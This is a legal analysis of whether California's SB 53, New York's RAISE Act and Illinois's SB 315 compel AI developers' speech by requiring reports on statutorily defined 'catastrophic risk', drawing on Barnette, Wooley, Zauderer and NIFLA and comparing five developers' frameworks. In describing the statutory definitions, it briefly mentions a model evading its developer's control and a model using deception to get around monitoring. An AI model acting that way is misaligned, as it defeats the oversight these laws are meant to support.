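# Compelled speech and government-defined risk terms in AI developers' safety reports

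## AI safety reports and the rule against compelled speech

California, New York and Illinois require the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models to publish documents about how they handle the dangers of those models. Courts have long read the First Amendment to the United States Constitution to limit the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A developer might test its new model and believe that the model could not cause a catastrophe. California law would still require it to publish a document about "catastrophic risk", a term that the legislature defined. The developer can write that its tests found no such risk, but it cannot leave the subject out. It might object that readers will take any report on a product's catastrophic risk as a sign that the state's worry should be taken seriously. The legal question is whether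 California has made the company express the state's opinion or has only made it supply information on a subject that the state chose.

### What the laws require, and why legislators chose disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The act's full text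 appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws.

Very few companies fall under the act. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Any company that trains such a model must publish a short transparency report with each release, giving facts such as the release date and the intended uses. The duties that concern risk apply only to large frontier developers, whose gross revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they assess and reduce it. They must also summarize their risk assessments and the results in each transparency report. Two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI write in *First Amendment Questions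 for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) that New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements. Illinois has a similar law.

California legislators turned to disclosure after Governor Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability and undergo annual outside audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the successor a "very light-touch approach" and noted that it set no particular standards for the disclosures. In the act's findings, the legislature also wrote that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It expected mandatory reporting to inform policymakers and the public about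 serious risks and to support accountability, competition and public trust.

Requiring an AI developer to publish its risk assessment may burden the company less than banning the release of a dangerous model, but it raises a harder First Amendment question because it regulates what the company writes. Courts sometimes apply a very deferential standard to laws that regulate conduct and burden speech only incidentally, upholding them if they are a rational way to address the problem. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Assessing Commercial Disclosure* that the Supreme Court has not often upheld laws on that ground. A state could use this standard to defend SB 53's requirement that large developers follow their frameworks, since that rule regulates conduct. The duty to publish is much harder to describe as anything other than a speech rule.

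### *Barnette* and *Wooley*

The rule against compelled speech begins with the U.S. Supreme Court's *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943). In 1942 the state's Board of Education ordered every public school pupil to salute the flag and recite the Pledge of Allegiance. Schools expelled children who refused, and their parents faced a fine of up to $50 and up to thirty days in jail. Families of Jehovah's Witnesses, whose faith treats the flag as a forbidden image, sued and won. The Court overruled its own 1940 decision and did not limit the right to refuse to people with religious objections.

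Justice Jackson's opinion distinguished teaching from compelled affirmation, a distinction that matters for later disclosure laws. A state may teach children about the flag and require them to study the country's history and government, but the salute made them declare a belief. Jackson thought the state needed more urgent grounds to command an affirmation than to command silence. He found it perverse that a Bill of Rights that guards a person's right to speak his mind should let officials "compel him to utter what is not in his mind". No official, he wrote, may "prescribe what shall be orthodox in politics, nationalism, religion, or other matters of opinion". Justice Murphy, who joined him, added his own exception for speech that the essential operations of government require, such as testimony in court, where witnesses must tell what they know.

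In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the rule against compelled speech from reciting a message to displaying one. New Hampshire stamped its motto, "Live Free or Die", on the license plates of private cars and punished drivers who covered it. George Maynard, a Jehovah's Witness, taped over the motto on religious and political grounds and spent 15 days in jail. The state argued that the motto helped police tell passenger cars from other vehicles, but the Court answered that the pattern of letters and numbers on the plates already did so. The state also argued that the motto encouraged state pride and individualism. The Court held that this interest was ideological and could not outweigh a driver's right to refuse to display the state's message, even though most people agreed with the motto.

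Justice Rehnquist dissented in *Wooley*, arguing that the First Amendment comes into play only when the state puts a person in the position of "asserting as true" its message, and that nobody reads a license plate motto as the driver's own belief. On that view, a developer that discusses catastrophic risk in its own words, and disputes the state's idea of it, has asserted nothing that it does not believe. The majority's rule is wider because it also covers making people carry a message without professing belief in it. But the majority left room for official marks with a practical function. It distinguished the motto from a state seal on a recorded document, which may carry a political symbol but serves to authenticate the paper. A state defending a statutory term could argue that the term also has a practical function because it settles which information belongs in the report. Whether that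 argument works depends on what the term conveys to a reader, and *Wooley* does not settle that.

### Companies, subjects and viewpoints

The rule against compelled speech protects companies too, even though a corporation, unlike a schoolchild or a driver, has no conscience. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that Florida could not force the *Miami Herald* to print politicians' replies to its criticism, and companies have relied on that line of cases ever since. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a pro-business advocacy group, describes the case law as forbidding "state-sponsored ventriloquism of private actors" and lists Twitter among the speakers courts have protected. When a government makes a company publish information about its products, it regulates the company's speech, as Sokhansanj and Arnold put it, and some form of First Amendment review follows.

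Courts decide how strictly to review a law based first on whether it is content-based, meaning that it applies because of the speech's subject or message. A duty to publish information on a specific subject is usually content-based, even if the subject is dull and the speaker may write whatever it likes about it. Viewpoint-based laws, which favor one opinion on a subject over another, are a narrower and more suspect group of content-based laws. A city regulates a subject if it orders landlords to publish their fire inspection results, but it compels a viewpoint if it orders them to publish that the city's fire code is too weak.

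Viewpoint compulsion is the most serious objection a developer can raise, but a developer that fails to prove it can still win. Even if the law is neutral between opinions, the state must justify it, and a content-based law is presumptively unconstitutional unless some exception lowers the standard.

### The three tests

Courts measure compelled speech against one of three tests. Sokhansanj and Arnold give their elements and a rough account of how laws fare under each:

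| Test | Where it applies | What must be true for the law to stand | How laws fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based laws, by default | The state has a compelling interest, and the law is narrowly tailored to it | They rarely survive |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Commercial speech | The state's interest is substantial; the law directly advances it; the law is no more extensive than necessary | They can survive |
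| *Zauderer* review | Required disclosures in commercial speech; courts dispute how far it extends | The disclosure is purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome | Most survive |

Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that it could not achieve its purpose, however good, with less intrusion on speech. New Hampshire's argument about identifying cars failed this test. *Central Hudson*, a 1980 case about a utility's advertising, allows a looser fit between a law and its purpose, but the government must still show that the law does some good and does not demand much more speech than its purpose needs.

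The most lenient test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985). Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe him no legal fees. He did not mention that they might still have to pay certain expenses, as Ohio required. The Court upheld the requirement. The missing fact was about his own services, nobody disputed it, and without it a client could easily misread the offer. Most of the later argument is about how far the decision applies beyond that setting. Many courts have applied it to warnings and labels that do not correct misleading advertisements, but a minority of judges would limit it to cases of deception.

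The choice among these tests may well decide a case about safety reports. The same requirement to summarize risk assessments could easily pass under *Zauderer* as a factual disclosure and fail under strict scrutiny.

### What *NIFLA v. Becerra* did to "uncontroversial"

For three decades, courts that applied the *Zauderer* standard gave little weight to the word "uncontroversial" and looked only at whether the required statement was true, according to *The Demise of Zauderer* (2019), an article in the *Minnesota Law Review*. That changed with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), known as *NIFLA*.

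California had required two notices from crisis pregnancy centers, most of which oppose abortion. Licensed clinics had to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost family planning, prenatal care and abortion, and give them a telephone number. Unlicensed centers had to disclose that they were not licensed medical facilities, both on site in 48-point type and in every advertisement, in as many as 13 languages in some counties. Although both statements were accurate, the Court found, by five votes to four, that the notices were likely unconstitutional.

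The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to the notice for licensed clinics because the notice concerned services that the state provided, whereas Zauderer's disclosure had concerned the terms of his own services, and because one of the state's services was abortion, which is not an "uncontroversial" topic. Assuming that intermediate scrutiny might apply, the Court found that the notice failed even that test, since the law left out many other clinics that served the same low-income women and California could have run its own information campaign. The notice for unlicensed centers failed even if *Zauderer* governed it. A required disclosure must cure a harm that is "potentially real not purely hypothetical", and California could not show that women mistook these centers for licensed clinics.

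The first of the Court's two reasons poses little problem for a safety report requirement, since the report concerns the developer's own model. The second is harder for the state. The Supreme Court did not define "uncontroversial", and lower courts have since read it in two ways. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a required warning about cell phone radiation, although scientists disagreed about the danger, because the warning did not make retailers take sides in a heated political controversy. Later panels of the same court struck down cancer warnings for acrylamide and the weedkiller glyphosate because the science was in dispute. On the first reading, a developer challenging the requirement has to show that catastrophic AI risk is a heated political controversy. On the second, it need only show that experts disagree, and the Assembly committee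 that considered SB 53 in September 2025 wrote that experts disagreed considerably about the extent of the risk from rogue or deceptive AI.

The clinics in *NIFLA* also argued that the notices discriminated by viewpoint. The majority called those concerns serious but did not rule on them, since the notices failed on other grounds. *NIFLA* is therefore strong authority on scripts and controversial topics, but much weaker authority on when a government-drafted disclosure amounts to a compelled opinion.

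### Rulings made before trial

*NIFLA*, like most of the rulings that bear on AI disclosure, concerned a preliminary injunction, which stops the government from enforcing a law while the lawsuit continues, and not a final judgment against the law. To get a preliminary injunction, a challenger must persuade the court, among other things, that it is "likely to succeed on the merits", meaning that it would probably win once the court has heard the whole case. The judge makes that prediction from a partial record.

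A challenger can be denied a preliminary injunction and still win the case. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block AB 2013, a different California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data, but said in the same ruling that the challenger, Elon Musk's company xAI, had a distinct possibility of prevailing. The facts may look different after trial, but a court's interpretation of a legal test lasts longer. *NIFLA*'s reading of "uncontroversial" has shaped later cases even though it came before any trial. *Barnette* and *Wooley*, by contrast, affirmed final orders barring enforcement. As of early October 2026, no court appears to have issued a preliminary or final ruling on the safety-report laws, so any answer about them has to reason from decisions on other disclosure laws.

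### The order of the questions

A judge, legislator or company lawyer can analyze a safety-report duty in five steps. The order matters because the first two largely determine whether the lenient test can apply.

1. What words does the law require? SB 53 dictates topics and a definition but no sentences, whereas California handed the pregnancy centers a script.
2. Whose judgment do those words express? "Our tests found no such capability" is the developer's own judgment. A required rating on the state's scale might not be. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges already treat disclosures that merely explain a product more kindly than those that imply it is harmful, though no formal rule tells them to.
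3. Is the report commercial speech? If it is too far removed from any sale, strict scrutiny applies and the state will probably lose.
4. If the speech is commercial, does *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* govern? The answer turns on whether the disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, and on whether the court extends *Zauderer* beyond misleading advertisements.
5. Does the law pass? The state needs evidence of a real harm and a reason why this much disclosure, from these companies, is a fitting response to it.

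## What each statute makes a developer write

A court deciding whether SB 53 compels speech will have to read the act closely, because the term "catastrophic risk" has different legal effects in different clauses. In one clause it determines which tests a developer must summarize, and in another it helps determine whether the developer has broken the law by misleading the public. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (Goodwin, 2025) reports that Governor Newsom signed the act on September 29, 2025, with effect from January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois copied California's definition almost word for word, so most of this analysis also applies to their statutes.

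### The definition of catastrophic risk

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), harm counts toward the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion only if it all arises from a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 200 suicides over a year, the developer would have no catastrophic risk to report for those deaths, because they did not arise from one incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, because a separate section excludes lost equity value.

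Under the definition, expert-level help with a listed weapon counts however closely a person directed the model, but a cyberattack or listed crime counts only if no person meaningfully oversaw it. If a gang used a model to write malware and directed each step, that would therefore probably fall outside the second category. Expert help in making a nerve agent would still fall under the weapons category.

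Some of the wording leaves room for judgment. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the developer's work must "materially contribute" to the harm. The legislature did not set a probability for either phrase, so two companies with identical test results could honestly disagree about whether the risk is material.

The exclusions narrow the term further. Information that a model gives out does not count if people can find it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models. A tester assessing weapons risk therefore has to ask how much the model adds to what a library or search engine already offers. The legislature also excluded lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

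### How the legislature moved the line

In July 2025 the bill set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to that month's analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A catastrophic risk also had to involve a "dangerous capability", which the bill defined separately at the time. That earlier list of capabilities was looser in several respects. It covered a model that merely assisted in a cyberattack, and one that committed other crimes, including any serious or violent felony, with "limited human intervention". The harm could come from a scheme or course of conduct as well as from a single incident.

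By September, legislators had folded the list of capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk and lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50, leaving the $1 billion figure unchanged. They had also dropped schemes and courses of conduct, confined the cyberattack and crime category to cases without meaningful human oversight, and added the exclusions. In its September analysis, the same committee described the new definitions as narrower and more refined, and said that the amendments answered opponents' concerns. That description fits most of the changes, but the lower threshold, taken alone, brought smaller disasters within the law. Another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 or more people.

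Between July and September 2025, an incident with 60 deaths became a catastrophe under SB 53 because legislators changed the threshold, not because of anything that happened in those months. Like most regulatory thresholds, the number was their choice, and they could have chosen another. A developer can therefore argue that SB 53 organizes the developer's report around lawmakers' opinion of which disasters matter most. That argument is limited, because choosing what to ask about is different from dictating the answer. How much of the answer California has dictated depends on the verbs in the reporting clauses.

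### The frontier AI framework

The act defines the frontier AI framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a large developer must post it conspicuously on its website. The operative words are that the document "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten topics:

1. drawing on national, international and industry standards;
2. setting and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
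3. applying safeguards when assessments call for them;
4. reviewing those assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it widely inside the company;
5. using outside assessors;
6. updating the framework;
7. protecting unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to copy the model;
8. responding to safety incidents;
9. governing the process internally;
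10. managing risks from the company's own use of its models.

Because the act uses the words "describes" and "approaches", a developer must report what it does but may choose its own method. For example, it must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". It may set one threshold or several tiers, and the act does not say which test score, expert judgment or other evidence shows that a model has crossed one. The act specifies only the danger that the thresholds are meant to detect.

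It is unclear whether a developer could answer that it does nothing on one of the topics. The Assembly committee summarized the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and on that reading a company that used no outside assessors could write that it used none. The enacted text has only "how". The committee's summary is not law, though a court may consult it if the text is unclear. The legislature directed that the act "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which would help the Attorney General argue that a framework full of one-line denials is inadequate.

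A company that thinks catastrophic risk is negligible could object that it must still publish protocols for managing it, which presupposes that the risk is significant. The statute's wording partly answers this objection. The clauses about safeguards and outside assessors refer to "the potential for" catastrophic risks, and the clause about thresholds refers to capabilities that "could" pose one. A company can satisfy these clauses by describing how it would recognize the danger and respond, just as a building owner can file an evacuation plan without predicting a fire. Readers may still infer from a long plan that the company is worried, but the state did not write that conclusion into the document.

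Other clauses do make the developer say more than it might choose to. It must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version within 30 days with "a justification" for the change, though any reason will do. Because the developer must comply with what it publishes, each sentence in the framework can become the basis of a penalty, which gives the developer a reason to promise less.

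### The transparency report

The transparency report is due by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For developers below the revenue threshold, it contains seven facts, none of which concerns catastrophic risk: the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages the model supports, the types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

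A large developer must add "summaries of" four matters: the catastrophic risk assessments it conducted under its own framework, the results of those assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfill the framework. The word "summaries" leaves the length, level of detail and vocabulary to the developer. Because the summaries cover only assessments that the framework called for, the developer also has a large say in which tests it must summarize. However, it cannot report that it ran those tests without summarizing the results.

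The act does not prescribe a form for these disclosures. A developer can comply by putting the required information in a system card or model card, the technical document that companies commonly publish with a new model. The act encourages, but does not require, developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures.

A developer may also redact what it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the complete version for five years. It may not redact material because it disagrees with the state's definition of catastrophe or finds the material embarrassing.

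### What goes to the state in confidence

Because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company can use it, large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set and report in writing. The July version of the bill would have required companies to publish these assessments on their websites. The final act keeps them confidential, exempts them from the state's public records law, and requires the agency to limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

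A developer must report a critical safety incident to the same agency within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form must have fields for the date, a short and plain description, whether the incident involved internal use, and "the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident". These reports are also exempt from public records requests, although officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

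Only the Attorney General can sue for violations, and the maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version. A company can be penalized for failing to publish or send a compliant document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited false statement, or departing from its own framework. The penalty section names only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model has reporting duties but faces no civil penalty under that section.

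### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The text of the amended act is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and the codified version is the Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its definition of catastrophic risk has the same numbers, behaviors and exclusions as California's.

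New York's wording is slightly more demanding than California's. New York requires a framework that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" the ten topics, while California uses "describes" and "approaches". A developer that wrote only two sentences about its thresholds would have a harder time defending that description in New York, although "in detail" governs how much the developer says, not what it concludes.

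New York's larger departure is the power it gives regulators. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the act, and "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that serve safety and transparency. The word "consider" leaves it unclear whether the office could impose such requirements on its own. If it can, a later rule could prescribe wording, which the statute does not do, and a developer would then have a different and stronger case. The office can also set the form and contents of a disclosure statement that large developers must file every two years. The statute itself lists names, addresses, owners and contacts for that filing.

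Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), which identifies the annual independent audit as the law's notable difference from the other two statutes. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties begin a year later. The text sets no later date for the transparency report, so during 2027 a large developer in Illinois will have to provide summaries of assessments conducted under a framework the state does not yet require.

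The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* compels a kind of publication that California does not, an outside audit. A large developer must hire an outside auditor each year, may not have a financial interest in that auditor, and may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor describes whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, recommends improvements, and assesses its internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it, with permitted redactions, and a high-level summary of the findings. The company has to put someone else's criticism on its own website. The critic is a private auditor, not the state, and the company can publish a rebuttal beside the report, but a developer would surely compare this duty with the Florida law that made the *Miami Herald* print politicians'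 replies. The comparison is imperfect, since the auditor reports on whether a regulated company followed a law and the politicians were answering a newspaper's opinions.

Illinois also requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which affects how a developer publishes them but not what it has to conclude.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
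| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Statutory term | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Harm threshold, in one incident | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Same | Same |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations; revenue with affiliates above $500 million | Same | Same |
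| Published documents | Framework; transparency report | Framework; transparency report | Framework; transparency report with machine-readable summaries; redacted audit report and a summary of it |
| Documents sent to an agency | Internal-use risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days | Internal-use risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement every two years | Internal-use risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; yearly disclosure statement; redacted audit report |
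| Receiving agency | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; the Attorney General also receives incident and audit reports |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

### Four functions of the term

In most of the clauses where it appears, the statutory term "catastrophic risk" defines what a developer must report. The clauses on frameworks, summaries of assessments and internal-use reports all use it to identify the tests and protocols that the developer has to write about. Without the term, a developer might not know whether to include its tests for racial bias, copyright infringement or errors in medical advice. The term makes clear that the duty covers testing for help with pathogens but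 not testing for bias. New Hampshire claimed a similar practical purpose for its license plates and failed to prove it, but California has the better argument, because its reporting duty would be too vague to follow without some definition of its subject.

None of the three statutes prescribes wording or requires the phrase "catastrophic risk" to appear in a framework or a transparency report. A developer could describe its tests for weapons assistance, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control without using the phrase. Omitting it would carry some risk, because the Attorney General would have to be able to match the contents to the ten topics to see that the document complied. The phrase is most likely to appear in a notice to employees. California and Illinois require frontier developers to tell the staff who handle safety risks about their whistleblower rights, which protect reports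 of serious dangers "resulting from a catastrophic risk". That notice has no set text either, and it explains the law to employees without giving a view of the company's models.

The legislatures kept their own opinions in their findings, which developers do not have to reprint. California's legislature wrote that without careful development "there is concern that" advanced AI systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks. New York's legislature used the same cautious wording but omitted California's examples, such as AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. A developer that does not share the concern can comply fully without repeating it. The clinics in *NIFLA*, by contrast, had to post a notice that California had drafted.

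It is harder to say whether any clause makes the developer reach a conclusion in the state's terms. No clause requires a developer to state publicly that its model poses a catastrophic risk. The July 2025 bill came much closer. It would have required the transparency report to explain, "if the deployment would pose a catastrophic risk", why the developer had decided to release the model anyway. A company would therefore have had to either admit the risk in the state's words or, by omitting the explanation, imply that there was none. The final act has no such requirement.

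Under the act, a developer's thresholds exist to identify models with capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. If a model crosses one, the developer must summarize that result, and an informed reader will connect the crossing with the statutory danger. The developer can soften that connection by explaining what the threshold measures, why it set the threshold early, and how its safeguards reduce the danger. Although the state influences what the developer must report on, the developer chooses the threshold and reports its own test results and judgment.

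Incident reports put the most pressure on the developer. Two of the four parts of the definition of a critical safety incident depend on catastrophic risk. One covers harm that results when such a risk materializes. The other covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer that reports such deception must say why it qualifies, which means explaining to the state why its own model's behavior shows a greater risk of catastrophe as the state defines it. The Illinois statute is the most explicit, since it requires the report to give the reasons the incident qualifies "as defined in this Act".

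A developer that honestly thinks the deception was trivial does not have to file a report saying otherwise, but the Attorney General may disagree and seek a penalty for its silence. This puts real pressure on the developer to adopt the state's view, although only after something has gone wrong and only in a report that goes to officials, not the public. Justice Murphy's exception in *Barnette* for speech that government cannot do without, such as a witness's testimony, fits this kind of report better than it fits a document that a company must publish. A court could accept the public reports and still doubt this clause. SB 53 allows for that outcome, because its other provisions remain in force if a court strikes one down.

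The term's remaining function is to help decide whether a statement is false. All three statutes prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that writes "our model poses no catastrophic risk" may be using the phrase in its ordinary sense or as its own safety policy defines it. The Attorney General could instead test the sentence against the statutory definition, which has thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

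## The statutory definition beside the developer's own

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have each published a framework for managing the gravest risks of their models, and each treats California's term differently. These frameworks are the best evidence so far of how SB 53 affects companies' speech. If the act forced developers to express the state's opinion, all five should express roughly the same one.

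### Five vocabularies

OpenAI stays closest to the statute. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it presents as its frontier AI framework under SB 53, adopts the act's definition of catastrophic risk. But the document's working term is "systemic risk", which OpenAI takes from the European Union's AI Act and uses for the Californian and European categories together. It defines systemic risk to include foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 fatalities, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This paraphrase omits serious injuries, so an attack that maimed 300 people and killed nobody would cross California's threshold but not the one in the paraphrase. The omission probably has no legal effect, since OpenAI adopts the statutory definition elsewhere in the document.

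OpenAI also defines risks in its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy that predates SB 53. When it announced the new document, OpenAI said the framework remains the foundation for how it defines the most serious risks. The company warns readers that the framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk".

Anthropic had already split its documents in the same way. It was the first major developer to set out its plans for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Those plans, which Anthropic calls its Frontier Compliance Framework, cover cyberattacks, the four kinds of weapon the statute lists, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy continues as a voluntary policy.

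Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses "severe" and "significant" risks, with a set of capability levels for each, and Google wrote no separate compliance document. At a Critical Capability Level, a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google does not define either word by a number of deaths or dollars. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a staff member at the research group GovAI, welcomed the single document but criticized Google for not explaining how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice. Google's first footnote mentions SB 53 in a link to Anthropic's page about Anthropic's own compliance.

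Meta uses the statute's adjective with a different meaning. In Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, an outcome has to pass four tests to be covered:

- It must be plausible, with a causal path that testers can simulate.
- It must be catastrophic, meaning large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about in the same way without general-purpose AI.
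- Its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Meta's third test resembles California's exclusion for information that people can find elsewhere, and its fourth partly serves the same purpose as the single-incident rule. The two definitions still cover different events. Meta includes large-scale scams that cause "significant financial loss", which might not count as a single incident under SB 53, but its three risk areas omit nuclear and radiological weapons, which the statute lists.

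xAI has changed its vocabulary twice, and the dates are useful. In August 2025, before the governor signed SB 53, xAI (2025) wrote only of "significant risks". On December 30, two days before the act took effect, xAI (2025) issued a new version that referred to "significant risks, including catastrophic risks". It declared that the document complied with SB 53 and copied the core of the statutory definition into a footnote. Six months later, xAI (2026) published a version that mentions neither catastrophic risk nor California. It uses "systemic risk" and credits some of its terms to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Unless xAI has a separate document for California, it now describes its approach without the state's term at all. Whether the Attorney General thinks that this version covers everything the act requires is a separate question.

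| Developer and document | Main risk term | How the developer defines it | Relation to California's term | Stated disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Catastrophic risk, in its announcement | Four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage; loss of control | Cites the act and was written to comply with it | None apparent; Anthropic endorsed the bill |
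| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Systemic risk | Foreseeable and material risk of severe harm, including more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in one incident | Adopts, cites and translates it | None; notes that its voluntary policy may define the term differently |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Severe risk; significant risk | By capability levels, without numbers | Uses its own terms; links to Anthropic's compliance page | None apparent |
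| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | Catastrophic risk | Four tests, without numbers | Uses the same words in its own sense | None apparent |
| xAI, framework of June 2026 | Significant risk; systemic risk | Four areas of risk, without numbers | Dropped it after quoting it in December 2025 | None on the definition; doubts about loss of control |

### Room for dissent

None of the five companies appears to argue in these documents that California defined the term badly. They may agree with the definition, they may not care, or their lawyers may have seen no benefit in disputing it with a regulator in a compliance document.

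xAI, which sued California over its training-data law, comes closest to dissent. In both its December and June versions, it called exact scenarios for loss of control "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", citing the "speculation" that a superintelligent system might escape its developers and "wreak havoc on the public". Evading a developer's control is one of the three kinds of conduct in California's definition. xAI therefore cast doubt on part of the state's category in the same document that declared compliance with the act, and nothing in SB 53 forbids this.

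Meta expressed a milder doubt, writing that experts disagree considerably about how AI capabilities will develop and that many harms that could follow from loss of control may not be reasonably foreseeable. Since the statute covers only foreseeable risks, a developer that shared this view could argue that some of those harms fall outside the definition.

### A test result pointing to 200 deaths

The difference between the two kinds of definition is easiest to see with numbers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI may change those figures, but the example below holds for any developer's threshold well above 200 deaths.

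Suppose a large developer uses these figures as its own definition of catastrophe. Before a model's release, the company's testers find that it helps people with basic scientific training make a known chemical weapon, and that a search engine would not give them the same help. The company's analysts estimate that such an attack could kill 200 people and cause $3 billion in property damage.

The estimated 200 deaths are four times California's threshold, and the $3 billion in damage is three times its threshold. Both figures are far below the developer's own definition of a catastrophe. "Thousands" of deaths naturally means at least 2,000, and "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, so the deaths are 10 percent of the developer's minimum and the damage is 1.5 percent.

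Because chemical weapons are on SB 53's list, the developer must treat the risk as catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material, even if the developer's own definition would class the result as a lesser problem. The transparency report must then summarize the assessment and its result. The developer may omit details that would help an attacker, but it may not omit the finding because its own threshold is ten times higher.

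The act still leaves the developer a wide choice of words. If each statement were true, it could write:

- "Our model gave people with basic training useful help in making a known chemical weapon."
- "We estimate that an attack of this kind could kill about 200 people."
- "We call an event catastrophic only if it could kill thousands, and this one does not qualify."
- "California draws the line at 50 deaths or serious injuries. We think that is too low."
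- "With our safeguards in place, we consider the remaining risk small."

The first two sentences give the information the state wants without using its term. In the next two, the developer openly rejects the state's judgment. The last may even lead to a different legal answer. Because the statute's word "material" leaves room for judgment, a developer with strong safeguards might honestly conclude that no catastrophic risk remains even as California defines it. It would still have to summarize the assessment behind that conclusion.

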